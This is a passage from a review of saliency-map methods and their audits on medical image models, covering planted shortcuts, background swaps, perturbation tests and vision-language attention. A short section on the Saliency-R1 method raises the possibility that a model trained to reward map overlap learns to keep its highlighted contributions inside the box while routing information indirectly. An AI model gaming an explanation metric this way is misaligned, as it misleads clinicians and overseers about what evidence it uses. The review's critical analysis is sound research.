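| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With 10 classes, chance accuracy is 10%. The object network therefore depended on the object and the scene network on the scene. A faithful method should give the object much more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. Among the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference.

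Yang and Kim then looked for false positives in the scene network alone. Removing the object made this network more confident in 86.7% of the images it classified correctly, so the object was less useful to it than the scene it covered. They counted how often each method correctly gave the region less attribution with the object present than with it removed. Random regions scored about 50%, and Grad-CAM and plain gradients scored highest.

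They also varied how much a network depended on the same object. In ten more training sets, a dog appeared in every image of one scene class, two classes, and so on up to all ten, always including bamboo forest. When the dog appeared in six classes or fewer, removing it from the test images lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points. When it appeared in seven or more, accuracy fell by 2 points at most. Grad-CAM followed this pattern closely, while the other heatmap methods changed much less, and Guided Backprop always showed the dog's edges.

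A last test is harder to interpret. Yang and Kim used an optimiser to make a dog-shaped patch that barely affected a network's output. Every heatmap method except Grad-CAM and plain gradients gave the region much more attribution with the patch than without it in over 80% of the images. They count this as a mistake, but the patch's effects for and against the class may cancel out, and their maps kept only positive values. A map that highlighted only the parts of such a patch that support the class would be incomplete, but not wrong about those parts.

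Grad-CAM's good results also depend on the benchmark's design, because the pasted objects were a third to half the size of the scene, large enough for a coarse grid to find. Yang and Kim regard their benchmark as an easy test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones, and one that passes may still be wrong on real photographs.

### Planted shortcuts

Hospitals usually worry about cues that nobody has noticed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, the model had to sort patients by bone age, and every image of the youngest group carried the tag "MGH".

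They did not assume that the networks would learn the cue. For a cue and its class $j$, they measured

$$P\big(\text{output is } j \text{ with the cue added} \;\big|\; \text{output is not } j \text{ without it}\big)$$

If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older patients makes the network put 90 of them in the youngest group, the score is 0.90. A network counted as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

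To compare maps, they used SSIM, a measure of how alike two pictures look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The ideal map highlights the tag and nothing else. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Desired similarity | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
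| Network relying on the tag, tagged images, against the ideal map | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network, tagged images, against the ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Network relying on the tag against clean network, untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row suggests that heatmaps can reveal a visible shortcut when the image contains it. In the second row, the tag also stands out in maps of a network that does not use it, which makes the heatmaps much less useful for detecting shortcuts. On the dog photographs, plain gradients even came closer to the ideal map for the clean network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to remove the tag and run the model again, but by itself it is poor evidence of a shortcut.

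The third row represents a user who does not suspect the tag and looks at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give such a user no warning. The maps of the two networks did differ, since three of the four figures show only weak similarity. But two networks trained separately may differ anyway, and a hospital normally has one network and no clean copy to compare it with. The blurred background was even harder to detect than the tag, and no method reliably revealed it even when the experimenters knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues advise taking images that contain the suspected cue and computing the map for the class that goes with it, but a user can do this only if they already suspect a cue.

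Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain more information than these comparisons show. They first tested the similarity measure on artificial heatmaps. Ideal maps scored 1.000 for finding a known cue, but maps of pure noise scored 0.965, so the measure hardly separated good maps from useless ones in their setting.

As an alternative, Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether a heatmap came from a network with a shortcut. For each cue, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, used 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on the rest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With Integrated Gradients and simple coloured 3D shapes, the classifier was right 98.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the cue. It did almost as well on images from other classes that lacked the cue,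 where the researchers could see no sign of a shortcut in the maps. On flat white shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time.

This shows that a shortcut can leave traces all over a network's heatmaps. The method is less useful for an unknown shortcut than the paper's title suggests, because the classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same cue it was later tested on. The classifier also outputs only yes or no, so a user would still have to find the cue.

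A small chest X-ray experiment shows how much the size of a cue matters. *When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook for MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, trains a network to detect pneumonia in children. Every pneumonia image has a bright square in the top left corner, and every normal image has one in the bottom right. The network is right on all the marked test images but on only 67.1% of unmarked ones. In one example, removing the marker lowers the probability of pneumonia from 1.00 to 0.40. The notebook computes how much of the attribution for that image falls on the marker:

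| Method | Share of attribution on the marker | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100% | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 57% | 0.86 |
| SmoothGrad | 27% | 0.89 |
| Gradients | 26% | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | 0.78 |

The marker covers 1.6% of the image, so Grad-CAM did little better than a uniform map. Its coarse grid suited Yang and Kim's large objects but missed this small square. Occlusion had an advantage because the notebook slides a grey square exactly the size of the marker across the image. The last column comes from a perturbation test that deletes pixels in heatmap order. The test ranks Grad-CAM above Integrated Gradients, although Grad-CAM almost entirely missed the cue. These results cover one image and one small network, but they show how a perturbation test can favour the wrong map when nobody knows which cue the model uses.

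Artificial lesions test whether a saliency method highlights only the evidence. Budding, Eitel and Ritter, in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, added such lesions to computer-generated noise and to slices of brain scans. The heatmaps varied strongly with both the method and the background. A hospital that chose a method for its good results on plain backgrounds could therefore get worse heatmaps on real anatomy. The lesion's location does not fully determine what a heatmap should show, because a network might compare the lesion's brightness with that of the tissue around it. A faithful heatmap would then highlight some of that tissue too.

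### Swapped backgrounds and the context share

Unlike planted cues, real backgrounds often have a natural connection with the object. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) kept the object in a photograph and changed the background. In ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, the original background is replaced with solid black or with the background of another photograph from the same class, the next class in the list or a random class. Adhikari and colleagues also corrupted the original background with fog, snow, motion blur, noise or pixelation.

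To measure how much a heatmap attributes to the background, they define a context share. If $A$ is the heatmap and $M$ is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the share for one image is

$$V_C = \frac{\sum A \odot (1 - M)}{\sum A}$$

A share of 0.4 means 40% of the attribution lies outside the object. They averaged the share over thousands of images and used five methods, including Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM. ScoreCAM weights each feature map by the class score the network gives when that map masks the image.

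Replacing the background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.9% by an average of 10.0 points, while corrupting the background lowered it by only 2.5. But among correctly classified images, the context share stayed fairly stable across backgrounds. It was still above 30% when the background was blacked out, and filling the background with noise or a mean value instead made little difference. Adhikari and colleagues saw the same in convolutional networks and transformers.

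Before blaming the maps, one should check how much the fall in accuracy says about context. Even a background from another image of the same class cost ResNet-50 6.3 points, and some of that loss probably comes from the cutting and pasting. Comparing backgrounds from the same class with backgrounds from random classes removes much of this effect, because both are pasted in:

| Network | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background | Difference between the last two |
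|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 89.6% | 83.8% | 5.8 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 only | 95.8% | 90.7% | 76.2% | 14.5 points |
| ResNet-101 | 96.9% | 91.4% | 86.1% | 5.3 points |
| EfficientNet | 95.4% | 86.2% | 76.8% | 9.4 points |
| Vision transformer | 96.5% | 89.3% | 83.7% | 5.6 points |

By this comparison, the transformer and ResNet-50 relied about equally on the kind of background, while the ResNet-50 trained on the smaller collection relied on it far more.

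Some of the evidence supports the context share as a measure of reliance. With ScoreCAM, the share was above 60% for the network trained only on ImageNet-9 and below 40% for the ordinary ResNet-50, which matches the order in the table. When the background came from elsewhere, the share was also roughly 20% higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. The maps were computed for whatever label the network gave, so this difference would be expected if the new background had caused the mistakes. The stable share among correct answers may also partly reflect selection, because those are the images that the network still classified correctly after the change.

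Other results count against it. In one photograph, the network predicted places such as "lakeside", yet the Grad-CAM map highlighted a sofa. The share is also a proportion, so it stays the same if attribution to the object and the background shrink by the same factor, and it ignores area. Adhikari and colleagues found similar shares for large and small objects and infer that an object's size hardly affects reliance on context. But if the background's share is 0.35 both for an object that fills 40% of its image and for one that fills 15%, the background receives about 36% as much attribution per pixel as the object in the first image and under 10% in the second. Whether size affects reliance therefore depends on whether reliance is measured by the share or per pixel.

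The share of attribution that falls on the background depends on the method, most clearly when the background is blacked out. Grad-CAM's blurry heatmaps spill over the edge of an object, so some attribution will land on the background even if the network uses only the object. With Integrated Gradients and a black baseline, the share would be exactly zero for any network.

Adhikari and colleagues suggest that the maps highlight suppressor variables, but this explanation fits poorly because a suppressor cancels noise in another input, and neither a uniform black area nor freshly generated noise can do that. An empty background can also be relevant to the output. Blacking out the background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.8 points, and the border between the object and the black area shows the object's outline. A map that highlights the area near that border may therefore be faithful.

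The context share is therefore best read as a description of the heatmap. To test whether it also measures how much the model relies on context, a researcher could replace the background of each photograph and check whether the model's score changes most for the images with the largest shares. The researcher would need to compare individual images, because averages over whole collections cannot show whether the two vary together.

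### From planted cues to natural ones

Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used convolutional networks. For models that take both an image and a question, the nearest equivalent is a 2026 experiment by Belsare and colleagues. Its heatmaps did not distinguish a network that used the arrangement of shapes from one that only counted them. The experiment used simple grids, so it is only weak evidence of how well heatmaps of large vision-language models would work on hospital images.

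Natural shortcuts also differ from planted ones in ways that newer models will not change. A planted tag looks the same each time, sits in a known place and predicts the label almost perfectly. Some natural cues are similar. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Other natural cues have no specific location. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network that used the type of scanner to detect hip fractures. A difference between scanners may affect the whole image, which makes it more like the blur they planted than the tag, and heatmaps handled blur worst.

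Networks trained on a planted cue follow it in at least 85% of cases, while a network trained on ordinary images may combine several weak cues with sound evidence. A method that finds the only cue a network uses may miss one that shifts the score slightly. Experimenters also choose the cues, so their results cannot show how common shortcuts are in practice.

It is harder to establish whether a model uses a natural cue, such as a chest tube, also called a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tests models for collapsed lung on two public collections of X-rays and finds that they do worse when the images with drains are left out. This suggests that the models rely on the drain. But doctors place drains in patients they judge to need them, so patients without one may have smaller collapses that are harder to see, which would lower performance even for a model that ignored drains.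 An experimenter who planted a tag avoids this problem because they can remove it without otherwise changing the patient's X-ray.

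## Audits of medical image models

Auditors of a hospital's model don't know in advance which cues it uses, so they have no correct heatmap for comparison. Instead, they compare the heatmap with a radiologist's outline of the disease to test its plausibility, and they hide parts of the image and measure the change in the model's output to test its faithfulness. Most of the recent audits are preprints, released before peer review, so their figures may still change.

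### Two kinds of score

The simplest localization score is the pointing game, also called the hit rate. A map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the outline. A second score, $E$, is the share of the whole map's highlighting that falls inside the outline, or one minus the context share. A third, intersection over union, turns the bright part of the map into a box or region. It then divides the area this region shares with the outline by the total area the two cover.

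The usual perturbation tests are deletion, which hides image patches in order from brightest to darkest on the map, and insertion, which restores them in the same order. The area under the model's confidence curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

The two kinds of score can rank maps in opposite orders. In the chest-tube example, removing the tube lowered the model's score for a collapsed lung from 0.90 to 0.30, and removing the edge of the lung lowered it to 0.85. Suppose that removing both lowers it to 0.25 and that the radiologist's outline follows the lung edge.

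| Map (invented figures) | Pointing game | Score after hiding the first region | Score after hiding both | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the tube first | Miss | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Ranks the lung edge first | Hit | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The map that misses the outlined region is the one that is faithful to the model. A low localization score can therefore come from a bad map or from a good map of a model that uses context, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The deletion test cannot replace comparison with the outline, because it favours the map that highlights the tube even though the tube is a shortcut.

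In an October 2026 preprint, Akter and colleagues trained a brain-tumour classifier that illustrates this ambiguity. Without any special training for its heatmaps, it classified about 95% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in only 7% of those images. An earlier study had predicted tumour type in the same collection from information outside the tumour, including the anatomy and the choice of slice. The classifier may have used such cues, in which case the heatmaps could be accurate even though they miss the tumour, or the heatmaps may be wrong. The evidence does not settle which, and Akter and colleagues leave the question open.

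Early audits focused on whether heatmaps marked the right location. Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), a preprint that a radiology journal published the following year. Every method failed at least one of their criteria, and all did worse than networks trained to locate abnormalities directly. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues released CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists had outlined ten findings. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), three other radiologists also marked the images, so Grad-CAM's hit rate could be compared with a human one.

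*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a preprint from November, repeats the comparison on 520 findings. Radiologists hit the outline for 88.8% of them. Grad-CAM hit it for 57.5% with a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and for 38.1% with a vision transformer. The convolutional network's rate also varied between hospitals, from 54.1% on a larger set of findings at Stanford to 32.7% on X-rays from Vietnam. For an enlarged heart, it reached 96.4% at the hospital that supplied the internal test images.

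### What a map scores by chance

An enlarged heart is big and always in roughly the same place, so a saliency map can highlight it without containing any information about the particular image. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026), a preprint from October, measures how much of a localization score comes from this kind of chance overlap. It draws a box around the bright part of each map and compares it with boxes of the same size placed to one side, at a random position and at the centre of the image. A map contains useful information about location only if its own box scores higher than the others.

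On 984 boxes from a large American collection, the moved boxes located every enlarged heart by the loosest criterion, an overlap of at least a tenth of the predicted box. That left seven findings on which a map could do better. Grad-CAM and its forerunner, class activation mapping (CAM), beat the moved boxes on two to four of those seven, depending on the network and the measure of overlap. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's average score was slightly below that of its own moved boxes. Qiu also scored radiologists' outlines against those of other radiologists, and the radiologists beat the moved boxes on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, so the test is hard but can be passed.

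Box size also affects the score. With DenseNet-121, the typical CAM box was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's. Even if such a box contains the whole finding, its intersection over union cannot exceed 1/5.92, or 0.17. Two methods that highlight the same place can get different scores because one draws a tighter box.

Qiu's most informative comparison uses a map made without access to the classifier. This map highlights patches of an X-ray that look unusual compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. Averaged over the eight findings, its boxes were correct 50% of the time, against 48% for CAM and 53% for Grad-CAM. Because a map can score this well without any information about the classifier, the score cannot show that a map explains the classifier.

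Multiplying this map by the CAM map raised the figure to 60%, but the combined map was less faithful to the classifier. Qiu hid each cell of a 16 by 16 grid in turn, ranked the cells by how much the classifier's score changed, and compared that ranking with the map's. The rank correlation was 0.15 for the combined map, 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.22 for CAM. The gain in overlap also disappeared under two other rules for drawing the box, so the combined map is fragile even as a tool for locating disease.

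### Maps of dense breasts

Chance levels matter most when an auditor compares groups of patients. Dense breast tissue can hide cancers on a mammogram because it looks white, as many cancers do. In the November preprint *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested whether heatmaps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts. The audit applied three convolutional networks and three attribution methods to 1,345 mammogram views with a malignant lesion. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 44% of dense-breast views and 58% of the others. A randomly placed point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance does not explain the gap.

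Jaheen's second score compares the amount of highlighting per unit of area inside and outside the lesion. If $|M|$ is the lesion's area and $|B|$ the breast's, and $E$ is again the share of the highlighting on the lesion, it is

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/|M|}{(1-E)/(|B|-|M|)}$$

The median lesion in this collection covers 1.3% of the breast. If it receives 13% of the highlighting, it gets 10 times its share by area (13/1.3), and the rest of the breast gets 0.88 times its share (87/98.7). The ratio between them is 11.3, or about 3.5 bits, where each extra bit doubles the ratio. If the lesion instead covered 13% of the breast, the score would be zero, as it is for any uniform map. The formula breaks down when the lesion receives no highlighting, so Jaheen first mixes in 1% of a uniform map. This changes the score in the example only from 3.50 to 3.49, and a map that misses the lesion completely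 scores about −6.7.

On this measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts than in the others, which means a 45% lower ratio. But calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and only 31.8% in the others. Heatmaps scored 1.81 bits lower on calcifications than on solid lumps.

Invented hit rates can illustrate the effect of such a difference. If a map hit 70% of lumps and 35% of calcifications at any breast density, and every lesion were one or the other, its overall hit rate would be 0.413 × 70 + 0.587 × 35 = 49% in dense breasts and 0.682 × 70 + 0.318 × 35 = 59% in the rest. The overall rates would differ even though the map performed equally well on the same type of lesion in both groups.

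Jaheen adjusted for case mix, including lesion type and size. This removed 81% of Grad-CAM's gap in the second score, all of the gap for Integrated Gradients and about half of the gap for occlusion. Only occlusion's remaining gap was statistically significant, and most of it came from one network. On the pointing game, the adjustment removed about half of each gap. Grad-CAM still missed 7.6 more lesions per 100 in dense breasts, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

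Whether the adjusted figure is appropriate depends on why the lesions differ. If dense tissue hides lumps, so that doctors find mostly calcifications, density causes the difference in case mix, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the audit was meant to measure. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted only for factors unlikely to result from density, 63% of Grad-CAM's gap remained. The raw gap is still relevant to a patient with dense breasts because it describes the maps that patients like her would receive.

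Jaheen then tested whether the classifiers were using the lesions at all. He filled in each lesion from the tissue around it and measured how much the malignancy score fell, then compared this with the fall when he filled in regions of the same shape elsewhere. The classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment for case mix. Some of the maps that missed lesions may therefore be faithful, since a faithful map would highlight a lesion less if the classifier used it less.

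A perturbation test supports this reading. Removing the most highlighted pixels first lowered the score more than removing the least highlighted first in 94% to 99% of views, depending on the method and network. Yet Grad-CAM's peak missed about half of the lesions in the same collection. The test is lenient, since a map passes if its ranking is better than the reverse ranking, but it shows that a map can miss the lesion and still be related to the model's prediction. All the images were digitized films with a lesion that a radiologist had already found. In screening, where some cancers are completely hidden, the gap could be larger or smaller.

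### How to hide a region

Perturbation tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on what replaces the hidden region. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a September preprint, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured this effect for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran the deletion test with four ways of hiding a patch. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged but prevents the transformer from using the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four saliency methods and for a random order; lower is better.

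| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout is a class-specific form of rollout, Grad-SAM weights the attention maps by gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that skips averaging the gradients. Gradient attention rollout ranked first with black patches, and Grad-CAM ranked first with white patches or the darkest value. The differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the change in ranking is weak evidence that the two methods differ.

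The black column is more worrying, because all four methods scored within 0.01 of a random order and HiResCAM scored worse than random. The black and white values lay far outside the range of the scans, so the model had never processed anything like these patches. Its confidence probably fell because the patches were strange, regardless of which part of the breast they covered. An auditor who used only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps was faithful, although attention masking on the same model clearly separates them from chance.

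Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch without creating an unnatural image. This is a good reason based on the test's design, but it can't be checked against the evidence the model uses, because nobody knows what that evidence is. Attention masking also works only for transformers. The model was right on just 57% of the test scans, and the ranking may differ for a stronger one. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a faithful map should describe a weak model too.

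Plain attention maps are not class-specific, so the researchers also averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to match them. Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than plain attention rollout at 0.413. Part of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from showing what supports a particular class, which is what the deletion test measures.

These tests fill a gap left by the peer-reviewed paper that introduced this type of model, *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared the transformer's attention maps with Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network. A radiologist who did not know which was which judged that 57 of the 150 attention maps, and none of the 150 Grad-CAM maps, pointed to the core of the lesion. The paper concluded that the transformer was more explainable.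 The ratings show that its maps were more plausible, but not whether the network or the mapping method was responsible, since both differed. Poolpol and colleagues' results give some support to the attention maps' faithfulness, since deleting patches in the order of last-layer attention gave a lower area (0.407) than deleting them in random order (0.512). But Grad-CAM, applied to the same transformer, did better still.

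### Chest X-rays and vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer a typed question about an X-ray, and its attention provides a ready-made heatmap. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, a preprint from July, audited such maps for five models. Three were versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model: the original and two that researchers had fine-tuned so that rewording a question would change the answer less often. The others were LLaVA-RAD, built for radiology, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. The audit had three tests:

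1. On 637 X-rays from a collection called PadChest, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much of the strongest attention fell inside a radiologist's box. They compared the result with the same measure for shifted boxes, boxes far away and boxes of random size.
2. On 643 images from CheXlocalize, they scored the maps against radiologists' outlines with the pointing game, the share of highlighting inside the outline and a pixel-by-pixel measure, and compared them with shuffled maps.
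3. They hid each of 256 patches in turn with mid-grey, measured how the model's preference for its answer changed, and correlated these effects with attention.

In the third test, a positive effect means the patch supported the answer. If attention were faithful, patches with more attention would tend to have larger effects, so the rank correlation would be positive.

On the first test, the original MedGemma's attention was lower in the true boxes (0.037) than in any of the three kinds of control box (0.042 to 0.052). On the second test, the brightest point fell inside the outline in 44% to 51% of cases for maps that combined MedGemma's attention with gradients, but almost never for attention rollout or for Qwen3-VL. No method put more than 22% of its highlighting inside the outline.

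The third test gave these results on PadChest. The last two columns show the share of the total effect of hiding patches and the share of the attention that lay inside the radiologist's box.

| Model | Correlation of attention with effect | Effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, some layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
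| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

The MedGemma models depended on the outlined region more than their attention maps suggest, so a doctor who judged them by the maps would underestimate them. Qwen3-VL's maps instead overstate its dependence on the region, which received a fifth of the attention but accounted for very little of the effect.

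LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when given only the question, without the X-ray. Hiding patches therefore changed almost nothing, so the correlation compares attention with tiny effects. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that a heatmap is faithful only if the model uses the image and the map follows that use. A correlation alone cannot establish that the model uses the image.

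The lack of clear positive correlations matters more than the negative signs. The correlations are so small that attention was nearly unrelated to the effects, and they do not show that the maps reliably point away from the evidence. On 300 X-rays from a second collection, VinDr-CXR, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of about +0.06. When the researchers used only the size of each effect and ignored its direction, the PadChest correlations became more negative, between −0.18 and −0.28 for raw attention, rollout, attention combined with gradients, and Integrated Gradients. Two other methods stayed near zero, so changing the attribution method did not produce a clear positive correlation.

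Occlusion is also an imperfect standard because it can miss redundant evidence, which could lower the correlation for a faithful map. It therefore matters whether maps known to be better can pass the test. Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps as controls. The maps from both beat shuffled maps on every measure of the second test, which shows that the test can detect a map concentrated on the disease.

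The controls are less decisive than that suggests. For one control classifier, 20.9% of the highlighting fell inside the outline, so the 22% ceiling does not separate the vision-language models from a classifier that passed. On an insertion test, the same classifier's map beat a random order by 0.024. Sadanandan and Behzadan count this as a real effect, but they describe differences of up to 0.024 for the vision-language models as uniformly small. They also do not report an occlusion correlation for either classifier. Qiu quotes a correlation of 0.209 from the audit, but in the audit that number is the share of highlighting inside the outline.

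Qiu's own measurements help to close this last gap. With a similar 16 by 16 grid, his Grad-CAM maps for the same two types of network had correlations of 0.20 and 0.14 with occlusion. A positive result is therefore possible, though even maps of ordinary classifiers agree only weakly with occlusion. The vision-language maps look worse because they show no agreement.

A sixth model, CheXagent, does not make the relevant attention available, so the researchers measured how its answers changed when they hid the radiologist's box and when they hid a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the box had a much larger effect (a difference of 0.568), but on PadChest the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. A model can therefore rely on the diseased region in one hospital's images but not in another's, and this test reveals that without a heatmap.

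Sadanandan and Behzadan do not claim that all explanations from vision-language models fail, that the classifiers are better for patients, or that they tried every attribution method. They also note that a finding smaller than one patch may be hard to detect, and that they tested Qwen3-VL on a coarser 8 by 8 grid for lack of memory. They hid the patches with grey, and this kind of choice altered the results for breast MRI, but a check with other fills produced no positive correlation. They conclude that looking at these heatmaps is not a reliable way to find out whether a model used the right part of the X-ray, and the evidence supports this.

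### Training for better-looking maps

If a model's heatmaps miss the disease, a developer can train the model until they highlight it. The new heatmaps look like better explanations, but training can change a heatmap while barely changing the model's decisions. Anders and colleagues showed this by training a model to produce heatmaps in the shape of the number 42.

Akter and colleagues used a mild form of this when they trained a brain tumour classifier to produce consistent maps, since they never gave it tumour outlines. The training raised the hit rate from 27% to 36% and the share of highlighting inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the score on a third test, which removes whole regions, stayed at 0.57.

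However, the classifiers trained with and without the added objective may use different evidence. The study also used only one network design and one random seed, and its results varied between groups of patients, so it cannot show that the added objective made the maps less faithful.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, reward overlap with an outline directly. Their method trains general vision-language models, not medical ones, on questions for which people have drawn a box around the relevant part of the image. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

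$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + E$$

where the first two terms are 1 or 0 for a correct answer and a properly laid-out one, and $E$ is the share of the highlighting inside the box. Their heatmap adds up the direct contributions of each image patch to the words of the answer, including those that pass through the model's written reasoning.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Highlighting inside the box | Pointing game |
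|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuned on examples of reasoning | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Trained without the overlap reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Trained with all three rewards | 30.1% | 38.6% |

The full method raised the hit rate by 14 points, 6 more than the version without the overlap reward. Ordinary training for correct answers also moved the highlighting towards the box.

Gong and colleagues describe the outcome as more faithful reasoning, but they measure this by overlap with the boxes people drew. Their way of computing maps matched or outperformed rival methods in deletion and insertion tests, but those tests used a smaller model that had not received the overlap reward. It is important to check whether the maps remain faithful after training with the reward, because this training reinforces whatever raises the overlap score. The maps count only direct contributions, so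 a model could in principle learn to keep these inside the box while other information reaches the answer indirectly. A deletion test on the trained model would help to rule this out.

The overlap reward also appears to have changed more than the heatmaps. Average accuracy on nine sets of questions was 1.5% higher with the reward than without it, and a version trained on overlap alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6% of the full method. The improvement in answers would be hard to explain if training had altered only the maps. Rewarding overlap may therefore be a sensible way to teach a model where to look, but the overlap score is a poor test of where the model looks after it has been used as a training target.

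### Should a map have to look right?

A disagreement about whether explanations should aim to be plausible underlies these audits. Jin, Li and Hamarneh, in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), cite a review of 181 papers that proposed a new explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively. Plausibility was the most common of the twelve criteria the review considered, used in 68 of the papers.

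Defenders of plausibility argue that an explanation has to make sense to its reader. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people make sense of explanations partly by their plausibility, so an implausible one is hard to understand and therefore of little use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes plausibility among its criteria because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. The survey *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) goes furthest, calling plausibility "the most fundamental property that renders an explanation valid".

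That last claim cannot be right for a faulty model. The tube map is implausible but valid, and a radiologist immediately understands from it that the model is using the tube. Jin and her co-authors argue more generally that plausible explanations may be enough for understanding but are not necessary. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) repeats the objection that overlap scores rely on human knowledge, which is independent of the model.

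The more original argument in the 2023 paper is that a method chosen for convincing maps will also produce them for wrong predictions, and a convincing map increases trust in the prediction it accompanies. The paper calls these maps misleading explanations. For example, if a model is right about 80 of 100 patients and a doctor accepts its output whenever the map looks plausible, the doctor will accept any of the 20 wrong outputs that come with a plausible map.

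| (Invented figures) | Plausible maps, correct outputs | Plausible maps, wrong outputs | Plausible maps overall | Wrong outputs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 64% | 6% |
| Method B | 78 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 96% | 19% |

Method B's heatmaps are more plausible than Method A's, but a doctor who relies on them accepts almost the same proportion of errors as one who accepts every prediction. With Method A, the doctor rechecks 36 X-rays, 20 of them unnecessarily, but catches 16 of the 20 errors. The paper therefore recommends that developers stop maximising plausibility and instead examine how closely plausibility tracks something useful, such as whether the output is correct.

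This is a better target, but a system could meet it without being faithful. The system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which highlights sensible words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong, would meet it perfectly. Jin et al. avoid this problem by assuming that the explanations are reasonably faithful. Given the audits of medical models, someone has to check that assumption for each model before relying on it. Even then, the two aims can conflict, because a model may use the right part of the lung and still reach the wrong diagnosis, and a faithful map of that error will look plausible.

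The critics also accept that training for plausible maps may lead a model to learn features closer to those people use, which fits the results of *Saliency-R1*. They deny that this improves the method's ability to explain. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, since one side is often discussing how to train models and the other how to judge explanations.

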